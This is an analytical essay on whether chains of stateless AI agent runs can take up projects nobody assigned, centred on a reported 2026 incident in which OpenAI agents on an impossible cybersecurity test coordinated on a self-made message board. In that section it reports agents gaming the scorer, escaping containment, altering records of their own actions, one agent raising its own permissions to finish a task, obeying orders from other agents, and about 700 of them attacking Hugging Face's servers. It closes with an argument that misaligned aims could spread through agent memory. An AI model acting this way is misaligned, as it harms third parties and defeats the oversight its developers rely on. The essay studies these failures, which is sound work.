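# Telling assigned projects from self-originated ones across sequences of stateless AI runs

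## What a chain of stateless runs is, and what would count as its own project

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model outputs, such as running a command or editing a file. The model keeps nothing between calls. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, an essay by a programmer who was building such an agent, compares the model to a pure function, which takes in text, returns text and retains no history. A conversation seems continuous to the user because the software resends the earlier messages with every new request. When a new session opens with an empty conversation, nothing from the previous session carries over automatically.

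A series of stateless runs can still carry out a long project. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini describes nearly 2,000 sessions of a coding agent that produced a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks in early 2026. Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of the others, but later sessions could build on earlier ones by reading the files they had left.

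A *stateless run* is an AI session that begins with no memory of earlier sessions beyond what it receives or finds in its environment. A *chain* is a sequence of stateless runs in which later runs can read what earlier ones left behind. A *trace* is anything left behind that a later run can read. Notes, code, task lists and file names are traces, and so are posts on a message board, as in a case at OpenAI in 2026. A *project* is an aim that organises work over several runs, which sets it apart from a single action.

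The traces that carry an assigned task from one run to the next can carry other aims too. A run might write down an idea that no human asked for, the next run might mistake it for part of the assigned task, and after some weeks the chain might be spending much of its effort on it. Detecting this requires knowing how aims pass between runs.

### How the work carries over

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one design in detail. (A harness is the software that calls the model repeatedly and runs its commands.) The post compares the problem to a software project whose staff work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous one. Anthropic's engineers had seen agents fail in two ways. Some tried to build a whole application at once, ran out of space in the context window halfway through, and left the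 next session a half-finished feature with no explanation. In other cases, a later session saw that earlier ones had made progress and declared the job done.

Their remedy gives the first session its own prompt. That session writes a startup script, starts a progress log, makes a first commit (a change saved to the project's version history with a short message) and expands the user's request into a list of features. For a request to build a clone of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, all initially marked "failing". Every later session gets a different prompt, with instructions to make incremental progress and then leave a structured update for the next session.

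Anthropic's current developer documentation keeps this pattern. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that persists between sessions. It recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a feature checklist, that each new session start by reading them, and that every session update the log before it ends. When a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's system adds an instruction to the prompt for the model to view the memory directory before doing anything else, assume that it could be interrupted at any moment, and record "status / progress / thoughts etc" along the way. Because the instruction includes "thoughts", an agent that follows it will write down ideas as well as results, and the next run will read those ideas before starting work. Developers can narrow what the agent records, and Anthropic suggests wording for doing so.

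Carlini used a simpler set-up, in which a loop started one session after another with the same prompt file and 16 agents worked in parallel on a shared code repository. The prompt named the problem and told the agent to break it into small pieces, keep track of what it was working on, figure out what to do next, and continue until the result was perfect. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder and deleted the file when the task was done. Carlini also told the agents to maintain extensive progress files, because each new session spent considerable time orienting itself.

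Other chains run on a schedule. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) includes a sample prompt that runs at two each morning and has the agent take the top bug from an issue tracker, attempt a fix and open a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code). According to Anthropic's documentation, each run is a new session that copies the repository from its main branch, while the agent's changes go to separate branches by default. So a note written into the repository during Monday's run will usually reach Tuesday's only if somebody merges it or the prompt tells the run to check the other branch. A person can therefore connect one run to the next without having set any of the chain's aims, because merging a note makes it available to later runs, which is much weaker than asking for the work it proposes.

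Runs can also receive human instructions and agents' notes together. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one kind of file for instructions that people write and another for notes that the agent writes for itself, including notes on ongoing work and decisions. It loads both at the start of every session, though only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index for the agent's notes. Anthropic warns that the model treats both as context and isn't guaranteed to follow them strictly. The type of file doesn't establish who wrote a given line, because Claude can draft the instruction file and add to it on request, and people can edit the agent's notes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported on a newer feature that lets Anthropic's hosted agents review recent sessions and store useful memories for future tasks. This makes authorship even harder to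 determine, since a note may come from the later review rather than from any run that did the work.

A little notation shows where an extra aim could get in. In their survey of the field, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write an agent's choice of action as

a = π(o, m, Q)

where π is the agent's policy (in effect the model), o is what the agent observes, m is what it retrieves from memory, and Q is the task specification, such as a user's instruction. They treat Q as fixed within a task. Memory changes by two operations: one turns the agent's recent output, which may include partial plans, into candidate memories, and the other merges those candidates into the store. Nothing in the formula confines aims to Q. A partial plan can enter the store in one run and come back as part of m in the next, where it can direct the work much as Q does. An agent whose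 instruction never changes can still change what it works on.

### A later run is different from a summarised one

Some agents work for hours in a single run. A model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), so the software can shorten a conversation that nears the limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines compaction as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. The run then continues with the shortened history.

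In an engineering post of March 2026, Anthropic contrasts compaction with a context reset, which clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file. The choice between them has depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, and compaction did not fix this, so the engineers used resets. Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so they went back to one continuous session with compaction. A job that lasts several hours may therefore be a chain or a single run, and one has to look at the harness to know which. In the system that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a log of all events sits outside the model's context, and after a crash a new copy of the harness can fetch the log and resume from the last event. This counts as the same run continuing, since the whole record is available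 to it.

The model is stateless in all of these cases, and some text always stands in for what came before, but the text differs in a way that matters for tracing aims. In a chain with a standing instruction, each run receives the human's original words, and all other information about earlier work reaches it through traces that an investigator can list. A summary may instead combine the user's request, the agent's plans and the results so far into one text in the model's own wording. *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents* reports that summaries lost the original prompt and specific constraints. Claude Code partly guards against this by rereading the main instruction file from disk after compaction, though Anthropic notes that instructions given only in conversation can still disappear. An aim that looks unrequested after a summary could therefore be a garbled version of something the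 user did say. The same confusion can arise in a chain when its notes paraphrase the instruction, but there the original is still available for comparison.

### Where a project can come from

Humans set most projects outright. Carlini wanted a compiler with no outside dependencies that could compile the Linux kernel, and said so.

Other projects are steps towards goals that humans set. Carlini let the agents choose the steps and had no process for managing high-level goals. Agents usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. Once the compiler passed 99% of its test suite, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile. This work belongs to the assigned job even if nobody wrote "compile SQLite" in the original prompt. An *assigned project*, then, is a project that humans specified or a step needed to carry one out.

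Outsiders can also supply an aim, which results in a *planted project*. Agents that triage bug reports or respond to alerts routinely read text written by strangers. Anthropic's service can run a saved prompt on a schedule, and it also lets another program, such as a monitoring tool, start a run on demand. That program's request can include free text, such as the body of an alert, which Anthropic passes to the model with the saved prompt. Claude Code shows an approval dialog before it first loads instruction files that a shared project imports from outside the working directory, which Anthropic explains as protection against files that other people commit. Planting need not be malicious. An agent that humans told to fix reported bugs is doing assigned work when it fixes a bug a stranger reported, but if it treats a stranger's request for a large new feature as an order, it lets an outsider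 set its agenda.

Lastly, a run can introduce a *self-originated project*, one that no human asked for and the assigned task does not require. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that comes close to doing this by design. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, file tools and a memory file that lasted from run to run, and had it generate a task at the start of each run. If the user had supplied a task, the agent could refine, modify or replace it. Over several runs without a user task, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. The agent chose these tasks itself, but the researchers had told it to invent tasks. A clear case of self-origination would need a chain of runs that had a specific job and had not been told it could invent others.

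In practice, the hardest distinction is between a step derived from the assigned task and a project that a run introduced. In an example from Anthropic's March 2026 post, an engineer asked in one sentence for a 2D retro game maker with features including a level editor, a sprite editor, entity behaviours and a playable test mode. A planning agent expanded this into 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. Its additions included sound effects and music, an AI-assisted level designer, and game export with shareable links. The engineer did not ask for music, but the word "including" left the list open, and many human developers would have added it.

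The engineer had separately told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to weave in AI features. Those features therefore have a human source, but it is in a different prompt from the one the user typed. Someone who saw only the user's sentence and the finished program might conclude that the agent had a taste for AI features. Carlini's compiler could mislead an outsider in the same way. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to critique the design and restructure it, but without Carlini's account, both tasks might look like side projects that the agents had taken up.

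Even with every prompt in hand, "required" can be read strictly or loosely. If a step belongs to the assigned task only when the task would fail without it, much ordinary good engineering counts as self-originated. On the loose reading, a step belongs if it might plausibly help, so almost nothing counts as self-originated, because a capable model can usually give a reason why its next piece of work will be useful. I doubt that any definition removes the borderline cases.

 

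That zone widens as a chain continues. The feature list that the first run writes becomes the specification for every later run. A run that reaches the 173rd item finds an entry marked "failing" and implements it. The entry may not show whether the user asked for the feature, the task needed it, or the first run thought it was a good idea. All three look like assigned work to the later run.

Whether a project was requested is also a separate question from whether it was forbidden or harmful. Anthropic's scheduled runs don't ask for approval while they work, and by default they can use every outside service the user has connected, including to write to it, though Anthropic advises users to remove the services a run does not need. If a run assigned to fix bugs also posted a weekly newsletter to the team's chat, it would be doing something that its permissions allow but nobody requested. The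 music in the game maker was unrequested by the user, permitted, and probably welcome. Assigned work can also be blocked, as when a user asks for a change to a branch that the settings protect, and people can explicitly assign harmful projects. Evidence that a project did damage or broke a rule therefore does not show whether it was assigned or self-originated.

### Three questions about one project

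People who ask whether a project is "the agent's own" may be asking who first wrote the aim down, what keeps the project going, or whether other runs would have started it anyway. The answers can differ for the same project, as the small agent that Nachkov and colleagues built shows.

That agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, and the next run then generated the same task again. Each run came up with the aim afresh because of this gap in the memory file, but anyone reading the logs would see one aim lasting across several runs and might well credit the memory file with preserving it. By contrast, when a user supplied an aim by steering the agent towards more novel tasks, the agent adjusted in the next run, but the effect soon wore off because it had not stored the feedback. To explain why the agent favoured calculators and prime checkers, Nachkov and colleagues point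 to the training data, where such programs are common. If they are right, many other runs of the same model would have started similar projects, whoever wrote the first note.

These observations are qualitative, with no counts, and come from a small 2025 model. The prompt also encouraged the agent to be curious. The observations are enough to show that the three questions can have different answers, but they give little idea of how often this happens with the much stronger agents of late 2026.

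In the notation of Hu and colleagues, asking who wrote the aim down means asking whether it first entered through the instruction Q, something the agent observed, or the model's own output. Asking what keeps it going means asking how much the work depends on m and on the part of o that earlier runs produced, since half-built code can lead a run to finish it even after the notes are gone. The last question is what π would do given the same Q and the environment as it was before any earlier run changed it. The chain's logs cannot contain the answer, because it concerns runs that never took place.

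The search for a project's first author has to cover both who wrote the words and who turned them into a task. Suppose a programmer left a comment in the code that a module "could do with a rewrite some day". Years later, a run reads the comment and adds the rewrite to its task list, and the chain spends a month on it. A human wrote the words first, but they were not an instruction until a run made them one.

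### An invented example: forty nights on one library

In an invented example, a coding agent maintains a software library. Every night for 40 nights, a schedule starts a new stateless run with the same instruction to keep the library's tests passing and fix reported bugs. Each run can read the code and the notes left by earlier runs, and it adds its own notes before it stops.

On night 6 the run writes "next: build a plugin system" in its notes. A plugin system would let other programmers add features to the library without changing its code. By night 40 the agent has made 300 commits, 105 of them (35%) for plugin work. The nightly instruction still mentions only tests and reported bugs.

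## The OpenAI message board of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI worked together through a message board they had set up themselves. OpenAI had started each agent as a separate run with its own test and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is much messier than forty nights on one software library, and people still disagree about whether these runs were pursuing their assigned task by bad means or had taken up a project of their own.

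Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own findings. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

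### Notes in a software repository, May to July

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many had no internet access, but agents could install software from an internal repository that they all shared. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It could not reach them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. While looking for a workaround, the agent happened to write a file into the repository.

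Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the repository gradually became a message board. The agent that left this early note was still pursuing its assigned task, but through a new channel.

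The board outlasted the runs that started it. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In it, one training run starts on 7 May and another on 11 June, the second for a new and "highly persistent" experimental model that could use messages left by earlier models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the models the company trained in May and June drove most of the activity in July.

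A team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident did not know the board existed or what it meant. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity took the repository offline. OpenAI found signs of a security breach and brought a rebuilt repository online on 6 July, which erased the board as a side effect.

### The July test

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. In ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the incident, an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Each agent was told to use only that vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent noted in its reasoning that the task included no instruction for agents to help each other. Another wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

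Many of the tasks could not be solved as intended, because the specified vulnerability gave no route to the flag. ExploitGym was not meant to include such tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is usable. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the target programs had this problem. OpenAI found that none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The figures measure different things, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, and a model could have found the flag by another route in a task that was impossible as intended.

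OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents with widely varying budgets, and many ran for several days. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one of two models, about 95% on the unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in the rebuilt repository. This started a message board that soon overtook another board agents had begun using some hours earlier. Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. About ten hours after the request, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a larger budget.

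*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a later experiment that reproduced this first step. Half of the agents had tasks they could not finish, and one line in their configuration listed a shared message board. That was enough for them to start asking for help there. However, the experimenters had supplied the board, whereas in July an agent had to think of making one.

### What the agents worked on together

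In the early hours, the agents mostly collaborated on finding valid solutions to the assigned tasks. OpenAI had not allowed them to help each other, but they were still pursuing the aim it had set. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to get a passing score without a valid solution.

The change followed from a mistaken belief about the scorer. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the exercise. They had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag and reject any obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days on the problem of getting past the supposed check.

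This belief led to two kinds of joint project. One was to find a general method of getting a passing score that would work for agents with many different tasks, and the other was to learn how the scorer worked. Dozens or hundreds of agents took part. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. Along the way, agents got past the containment meant to keep them off the internet, and some altered parts of the records of their own actions.

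The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the search for information, as agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. Some began trying to access private datasets on 10 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Deviant Machines* (2026) points out that investigators agree about which agents did this but disagree about why.

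At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced three days later that it had been attacked. On 20 July, OpenAI, which had been investigating a separate alert, connected its agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

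By November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. Their point also applies to questions about goals. Even if no human asked for the joint projects, people chose to run persistent agents for days on a test that included impossible tasks.

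OpenAI's agents used other boards too. In September, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reported that agents had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis while working on what seemed to be a web-research benchmark. Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that independent researchers had identified more sites the agents had reached. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages cover only the main July board in OpenAI's repository.

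### Which parts form a chain

The May and June training runs come fairly close to a chain, since agents in the June run could read notes from agents that had finished weeks earlier. But each run had many agents working at once, so the sessions never formed a single line like the nightly runs on the software library.

After the erasure of 6 July, the agents that started on 7 July found no messages from May or June. However, the model behind most of them had been trained while the old board existed and might have kept habits from that time.

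Most of the July activity was among agents running in parallel. Agents that had started at about the same time asked each other questions, and the answers could change what both did next. This makes it harder to trace an aim to its origin. In the library example, an investigator can find the night the plugin system first appears in the notes, and every later run is downstream of it. On the July board, an idea could pass among dozens of agents before any of their runs had ended, and several agents could have the same idea independently.

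Some succession also occurred within July, when OpenAI started further groups of agents on the 10th and 11th. Those that found the board saw plans and results already posted there. Resetting an agent's virtual machine had a similar effect on a smaller scale, because it returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its posts on the board. Some agents seem to have stored backup notes there for this reason.

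Agents also picked up traces of earlier agents' activity after the period the outside investigators studied. Wijk and colleagues saw that a later set of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' convention for signing messages. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation run, agents based on a different internal model found and reused code and other material that earlier agents had left in the repository. This is the clearest case of one run building on another, because both the run and the model were different.

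The attack lasted only a few days, and activity fell sharply once its coordinators stopped. The project may have depended more on agents that were still running than on anything they had written down. But the agents had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which would have been a reason to give up anyway.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

The three investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI's offices between 30 July and 16 August. They had planned only the first, during which they worked with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about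 1,300 transcripts.

To check how complete this collection was, the investigators sampled 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a probable author for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The board had 1.2 million entries because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of fragments. Reassembling the fragments left about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and the investigators estimated that a few thousand more messages remained among the entries they could not classify. The figure of 700 attackers is less direct because it comes from an AI model that read the transcripts and marked agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack. It therefore includes some agents that may have taken part only briefly.

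Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them by hand. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no case of this.

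Some of the weaknesses bear directly on questions about goals. The investigators searched for large joint projects and team structures, but had time to read only a little of the results. Transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clock readings that agents happened to see. The estimates were usually accurate to within a minute, but the worst one in their test was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse the apparent order in which two agents had an idea.

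Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board, but nearly all the transcripts came from that minority. The transcripts show what agents did after finding the board, but not how agents with the same tasks behaved if they never found it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI proposed the last question. It also had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators say they marked every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

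The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One OpenAI researcher suggested that agents had followed requests on the board because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings, but that was also out of scope. The training runs of May and June and the events after 13 July were out of scope too. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the July rebuild. The evidence for the parts of the case that most resemble a chain is therefore almost entirely OpenAI's own account.

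## The view that runs only pursue what they were told

Perhaps the July agents had no project of their own. OpenAI gave each of them a test to pass, many of the tests were impossible, and the agents did whatever they thought might still earn a pass. On this view, a run has only the aims its instructions give it, and a project that looks self-originated is the assigned one, pursued by means nobody wanted.

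### Thompson's argument

The technology analyst Ben Thompson made this case in September 2026 in the newsletter Stratechery. He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the affair as "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" and a conspiracy among them. Thompson thought what Patel found strange had an obvious explanation, which was that the models were writing things down. Coding agents had become much more useful since early 2025 because their harnesses had them keep copious notes, and the July agents were keeping notes in a folder that others could read.

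Thompson adds that a model depends on written text even within a single answer, because it produces one token at a time, each from a fresh pass over everything in the context so far. In many respects, then, every token comes from "a fresh instance" of the model. When a run leaves notes for a later run, the model is relying on written text between runs as it always does within one.

If so, an aim's survival between runs needs no special explanation and is no sign that the chain wants anything. But this concerns only how aims pass from one run to the next. In the library example, the note about the plugin system reaches the next run the same way as a note about a failing test, whatever the source of each.

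Thompson writes that "it was OpenAI that gave the agents their goal", without any countervailing instructions about what they should or should not do. Thompson therefore attributes the surprising behaviour to a lack of thought by the people who set the test, and sees no evidence that agents have any volition or motivation. Thompson does not mean this to be reassuring, and quotes a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it pursues that goal by starting to turn the Earth into paperclip factories.

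Thompson overstates the lack of instructions, since Wijk and colleagues report that the task limited each agent to one vulnerability. But the limit came with a warning that other approaches would fail, so an agent could have read it as information about scoring as much as a rule of conduct. The exact wording would help here, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish it. ExploitGym comes with a few standard prompts, which a company can use or rewrite. Claims about what OpenAI assigned therefore rest on other people's descriptions of the prompt.

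A run can originate a project even if it has no volition. The run that wrote the plugin note might have done so because similar notes are common in software projects, but even then, nobody would have requested the plugin system.

Another sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, compares thousands of unsupervised agent steps to a game of telephone, which will almost certainly end in "a garbled version of your intended goal". This resembles Thompson's view, but if the goal itself became garbled, the agents stopped pursuing the one OpenAI had set, even though nobody chose the replacement. The July record fits Thompson's view better, since many agents kept a passing score in view for days. One of Newport's readers made a similar objection, writing that the agents' actions looked like a calculated line of reasoning rather than a strange tangent.

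### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It gives two main reasons why the attempt went so far.

One is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get an outcome that earns reward, without doing the task as its designers meant. OpenAI gives an example from training in which it told an agent to publish a post on a test website and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself wider permissions on the machine and changed it. Nobody wanted the agent to use that method, but it did so to carry out one line of its instructions.

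The other habit is persistence. OpenAI's models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more they turned to out-of-bounds methods. OpenAI connects both habits to training, which raises a separate question about where aims come from.

OpenAI says the agents were attempting to solve the tests, but also that they were not trying to do the task as intended and looked for ways to cheat. Both statements can be true if solving a test means getting a pass, and doing the task as intended means using the specified vulnerability. The claim that the agents pursued only what they were told therefore has to mean that they pursued a pass. That is a reasonable reading of a test, but it leaves out part of what OpenAI asked for.

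### The evidence from the unsolved tasks

The best evidence for the view is that the board's users came mostly from tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, though they were only 22% of the test (198 of 898).

If that figure counts each task once, the contrast is very large. The chance that an unsolved task came up on the board, divided by the same chance for one of the 700 tasks that some model had solved, is

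(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The figures also imply that agents discussed at most about 15 tasks that some model had solved. Since 93% of the discussed tasks must be among the 198, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks.

This is to be expected if agents were using the board to pass their tasks. An agent would then keep looking for help there only if it couldn't solve its task. If agents had wanted to collaborate for the sake of it, more of those with solvable tasks should have joined, perhaps delaying their submissions to stay longer.

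Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, which for some agents was far more than in any of its public products. Agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and end up on the board. The view explains this too. An agent tries the intended method first, then the obvious alternatives, and gets as far as asking strangers for ideas only if it has a lot of reasoning left.

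How long each agent ran could also explain both patterns. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, perhaps before it has found the board, while an agent with an impossible task and a generous limit has days to find it. Even if agents joined out of a general interest in working with others, the board would still have filled up with agents stuck on unsolved tasks, because they were the ones still running.

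Separating the explanations would require comparing agents that had run for equally long and had all found the board, some with solvable tasks and some without. If those without solvable tasks joined much more often, running time alone could not be the reason. The published figures don't include this comparison. I still think they favour the view somewhat, because extra running time seems unlikely to explain a factor of 47.

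A later experiment also supports Thompson's emphasis on instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a public product's harness and system prompt instead of the lighter, more generic prompt OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. Some of the company's product prompts explicitly encourage agents to stay within bounds. But the experiment changed the harness and prompt together, and it measured only one kind of forbidden method. An agent that stays within bounds can still take up work nobody requested, as the plugin system shows.

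The agents' stated reasons also support this view. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour for recruitment. The model tagged 97 of them as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for a solution or for records of other attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check the tags in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. That difficulty hardly matters here, because both motives concern passing the test.

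### When the project should stop

If this view is right, the extra project exists only to serve the assignment, so it should stop once somebody removes or completes the assignment.

In the library example, one could give a new run the same code and notes but ask it only to translate the documentation. If it kept building the plugin system, the original instruction could not be the cause. On this view, plugin work should also drop off on quiet nights, when every test passes and no bug reports are open. An increase would be evidence against the view, although a defender could reply that an instruction to keep tests passing is never finished, so a quiet night satisfies it only for the moment.

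A test with a definite end seems to avoid that problem, but the July runs had a different one. OpenAI's system shut an agent down after it submitted an answer, so nobody could see whether a satisfied agent would have kept working on the board.

This view has only indirect support. One agent proposed an experiment to learn about the scorer and prepared to take part, but dropped the plan minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task outweighed what the experiment could add. An agent that put the joint research first would probably have gone ahead. Another agent, which coordinated much of the board's work, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others reported no connection to the programs used in the test. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

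One reader replied to Newport that talk of goals is useful because it yields predictions, for example that the agents would have skipped many of the things they did if they had not expected a check on their methods. A cleaner version of the test would correct the agents' mistake about the scorer by telling them that only the flag counts. If runs only pursue what they were told, nearly all of the agents should then submit their flags and leave the board. If many stayed to work on the scorer anyway, or to help others, they would have some further aim.

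### How much "assigned" can cover

All of this assumes that the view could be false, but in its loosest form it can't be. Every action of a run follows from its prompt in the sense that the run would have done nothing without one. If that is enough to make an action assigned, then the plugin system was assigned, and so was anything else the agent might have built. "OpenAI gave the agents their goal" would then be true whatever the agents did, so it could not help explain what they actually did.

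An agent that follows another agent's order is also, in a sense, doing as it was told. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack, 25 cited an order from another agent or a division of labour, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. But these orders came from other runs, so we still have to ask whether those runs were told to give them.

The best reply is to narrow the claim so that work counts as assigned only if it serves the task's success condition, meaning whatever has to be true for the run to pass. A plugin system that fixes no bug and repairs no test then correctly falls outside the assignment.

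The reply is harder to apply to ExploitGym, where the agents worked to make their results look legitimate. That work did nothing to satisfy OpenAI's instruction, which required a flag obtained through the specified vulnerability. It also couldn't improve the score once the agents had their flags, because the scorer checked only the flag. It helped only to meet the success condition as the agents understood it, which was a correct flag and a record that would pass inspection.

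Judging the agents by their own beliefs seems fair, since a courier who drives to a customer's old address is still trying to make the delivery. But the evidence for those beliefs comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, and Newport warns that models sometimes produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached a decision. A sceptic can't easily trust the passages about the scorer and dismiss those about helping other agents. The 93% figure is more useful here because it doesn't depend on what the agents said about themselves.

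Even if we grant the agents' beliefs, some of the July activity remains unexplained. The model that tagged the 100 transcripts labeled 21 agents as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents mostly shared what they found with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and often joined a joint project without much thought about whether it would help them. Some built tools for another agent's task, in one case partly out of intellectual interest, and some gave up their own chance of passing. Self-interest might explain part of the sharing, since an agent that helps others may need help later, and the investigators found a few explicit trades. But it can't explain why agents passed on their knowledge as their own runs were ending.

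The aim of getting every agent to pass came only from the agents. A defender could reply that an agent that helped others pass was still working towards goals OpenAI had set, because OpenAI had assigned every one of these tasks to some agent. But OpenAI had not asked any agent to help the others pass, and it had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI comes close to conceding that the shared aim was the agents' own when it lists, among the causes of the incident, messages that led other models to "deviate from their goal".

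## The view that a chain can take up a project of its own

If messages can lead a run away from its goal, a later run might get its project from an earlier one. On this view, one run comes up with an aim and writes it down, and later runs read it and adopt it. The chain can then have a project that most of its runs would never have started alone.

In the library example, the run on night 7 finds the plan for a plugin system in the previous night's notes, builds a small part and records what remains. By night 20 there is half-built code as well as a note, and finishing the code looks like routine tidying. No run after night 6 has to come up with the idea, or even have much preference for it.

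### Mallen's argument

Alex Mallen sets out a more alarming version in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. Mallen worries that an AI could behave well when its developer tests it and later acquire a dangerous aim through its memory. Mallen uses "memetic spread" to mean a process in which long-term memory makes a rare disposition more common or more powerful.

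In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes objects to how the company that built it treats AI systems. Usually it does something minor about this. Occasionally it also leaves a note, in memory that humans can't read, that makes future runs more inclined to act. Eventually the aim might become strong enough to motivate taking power from the company.

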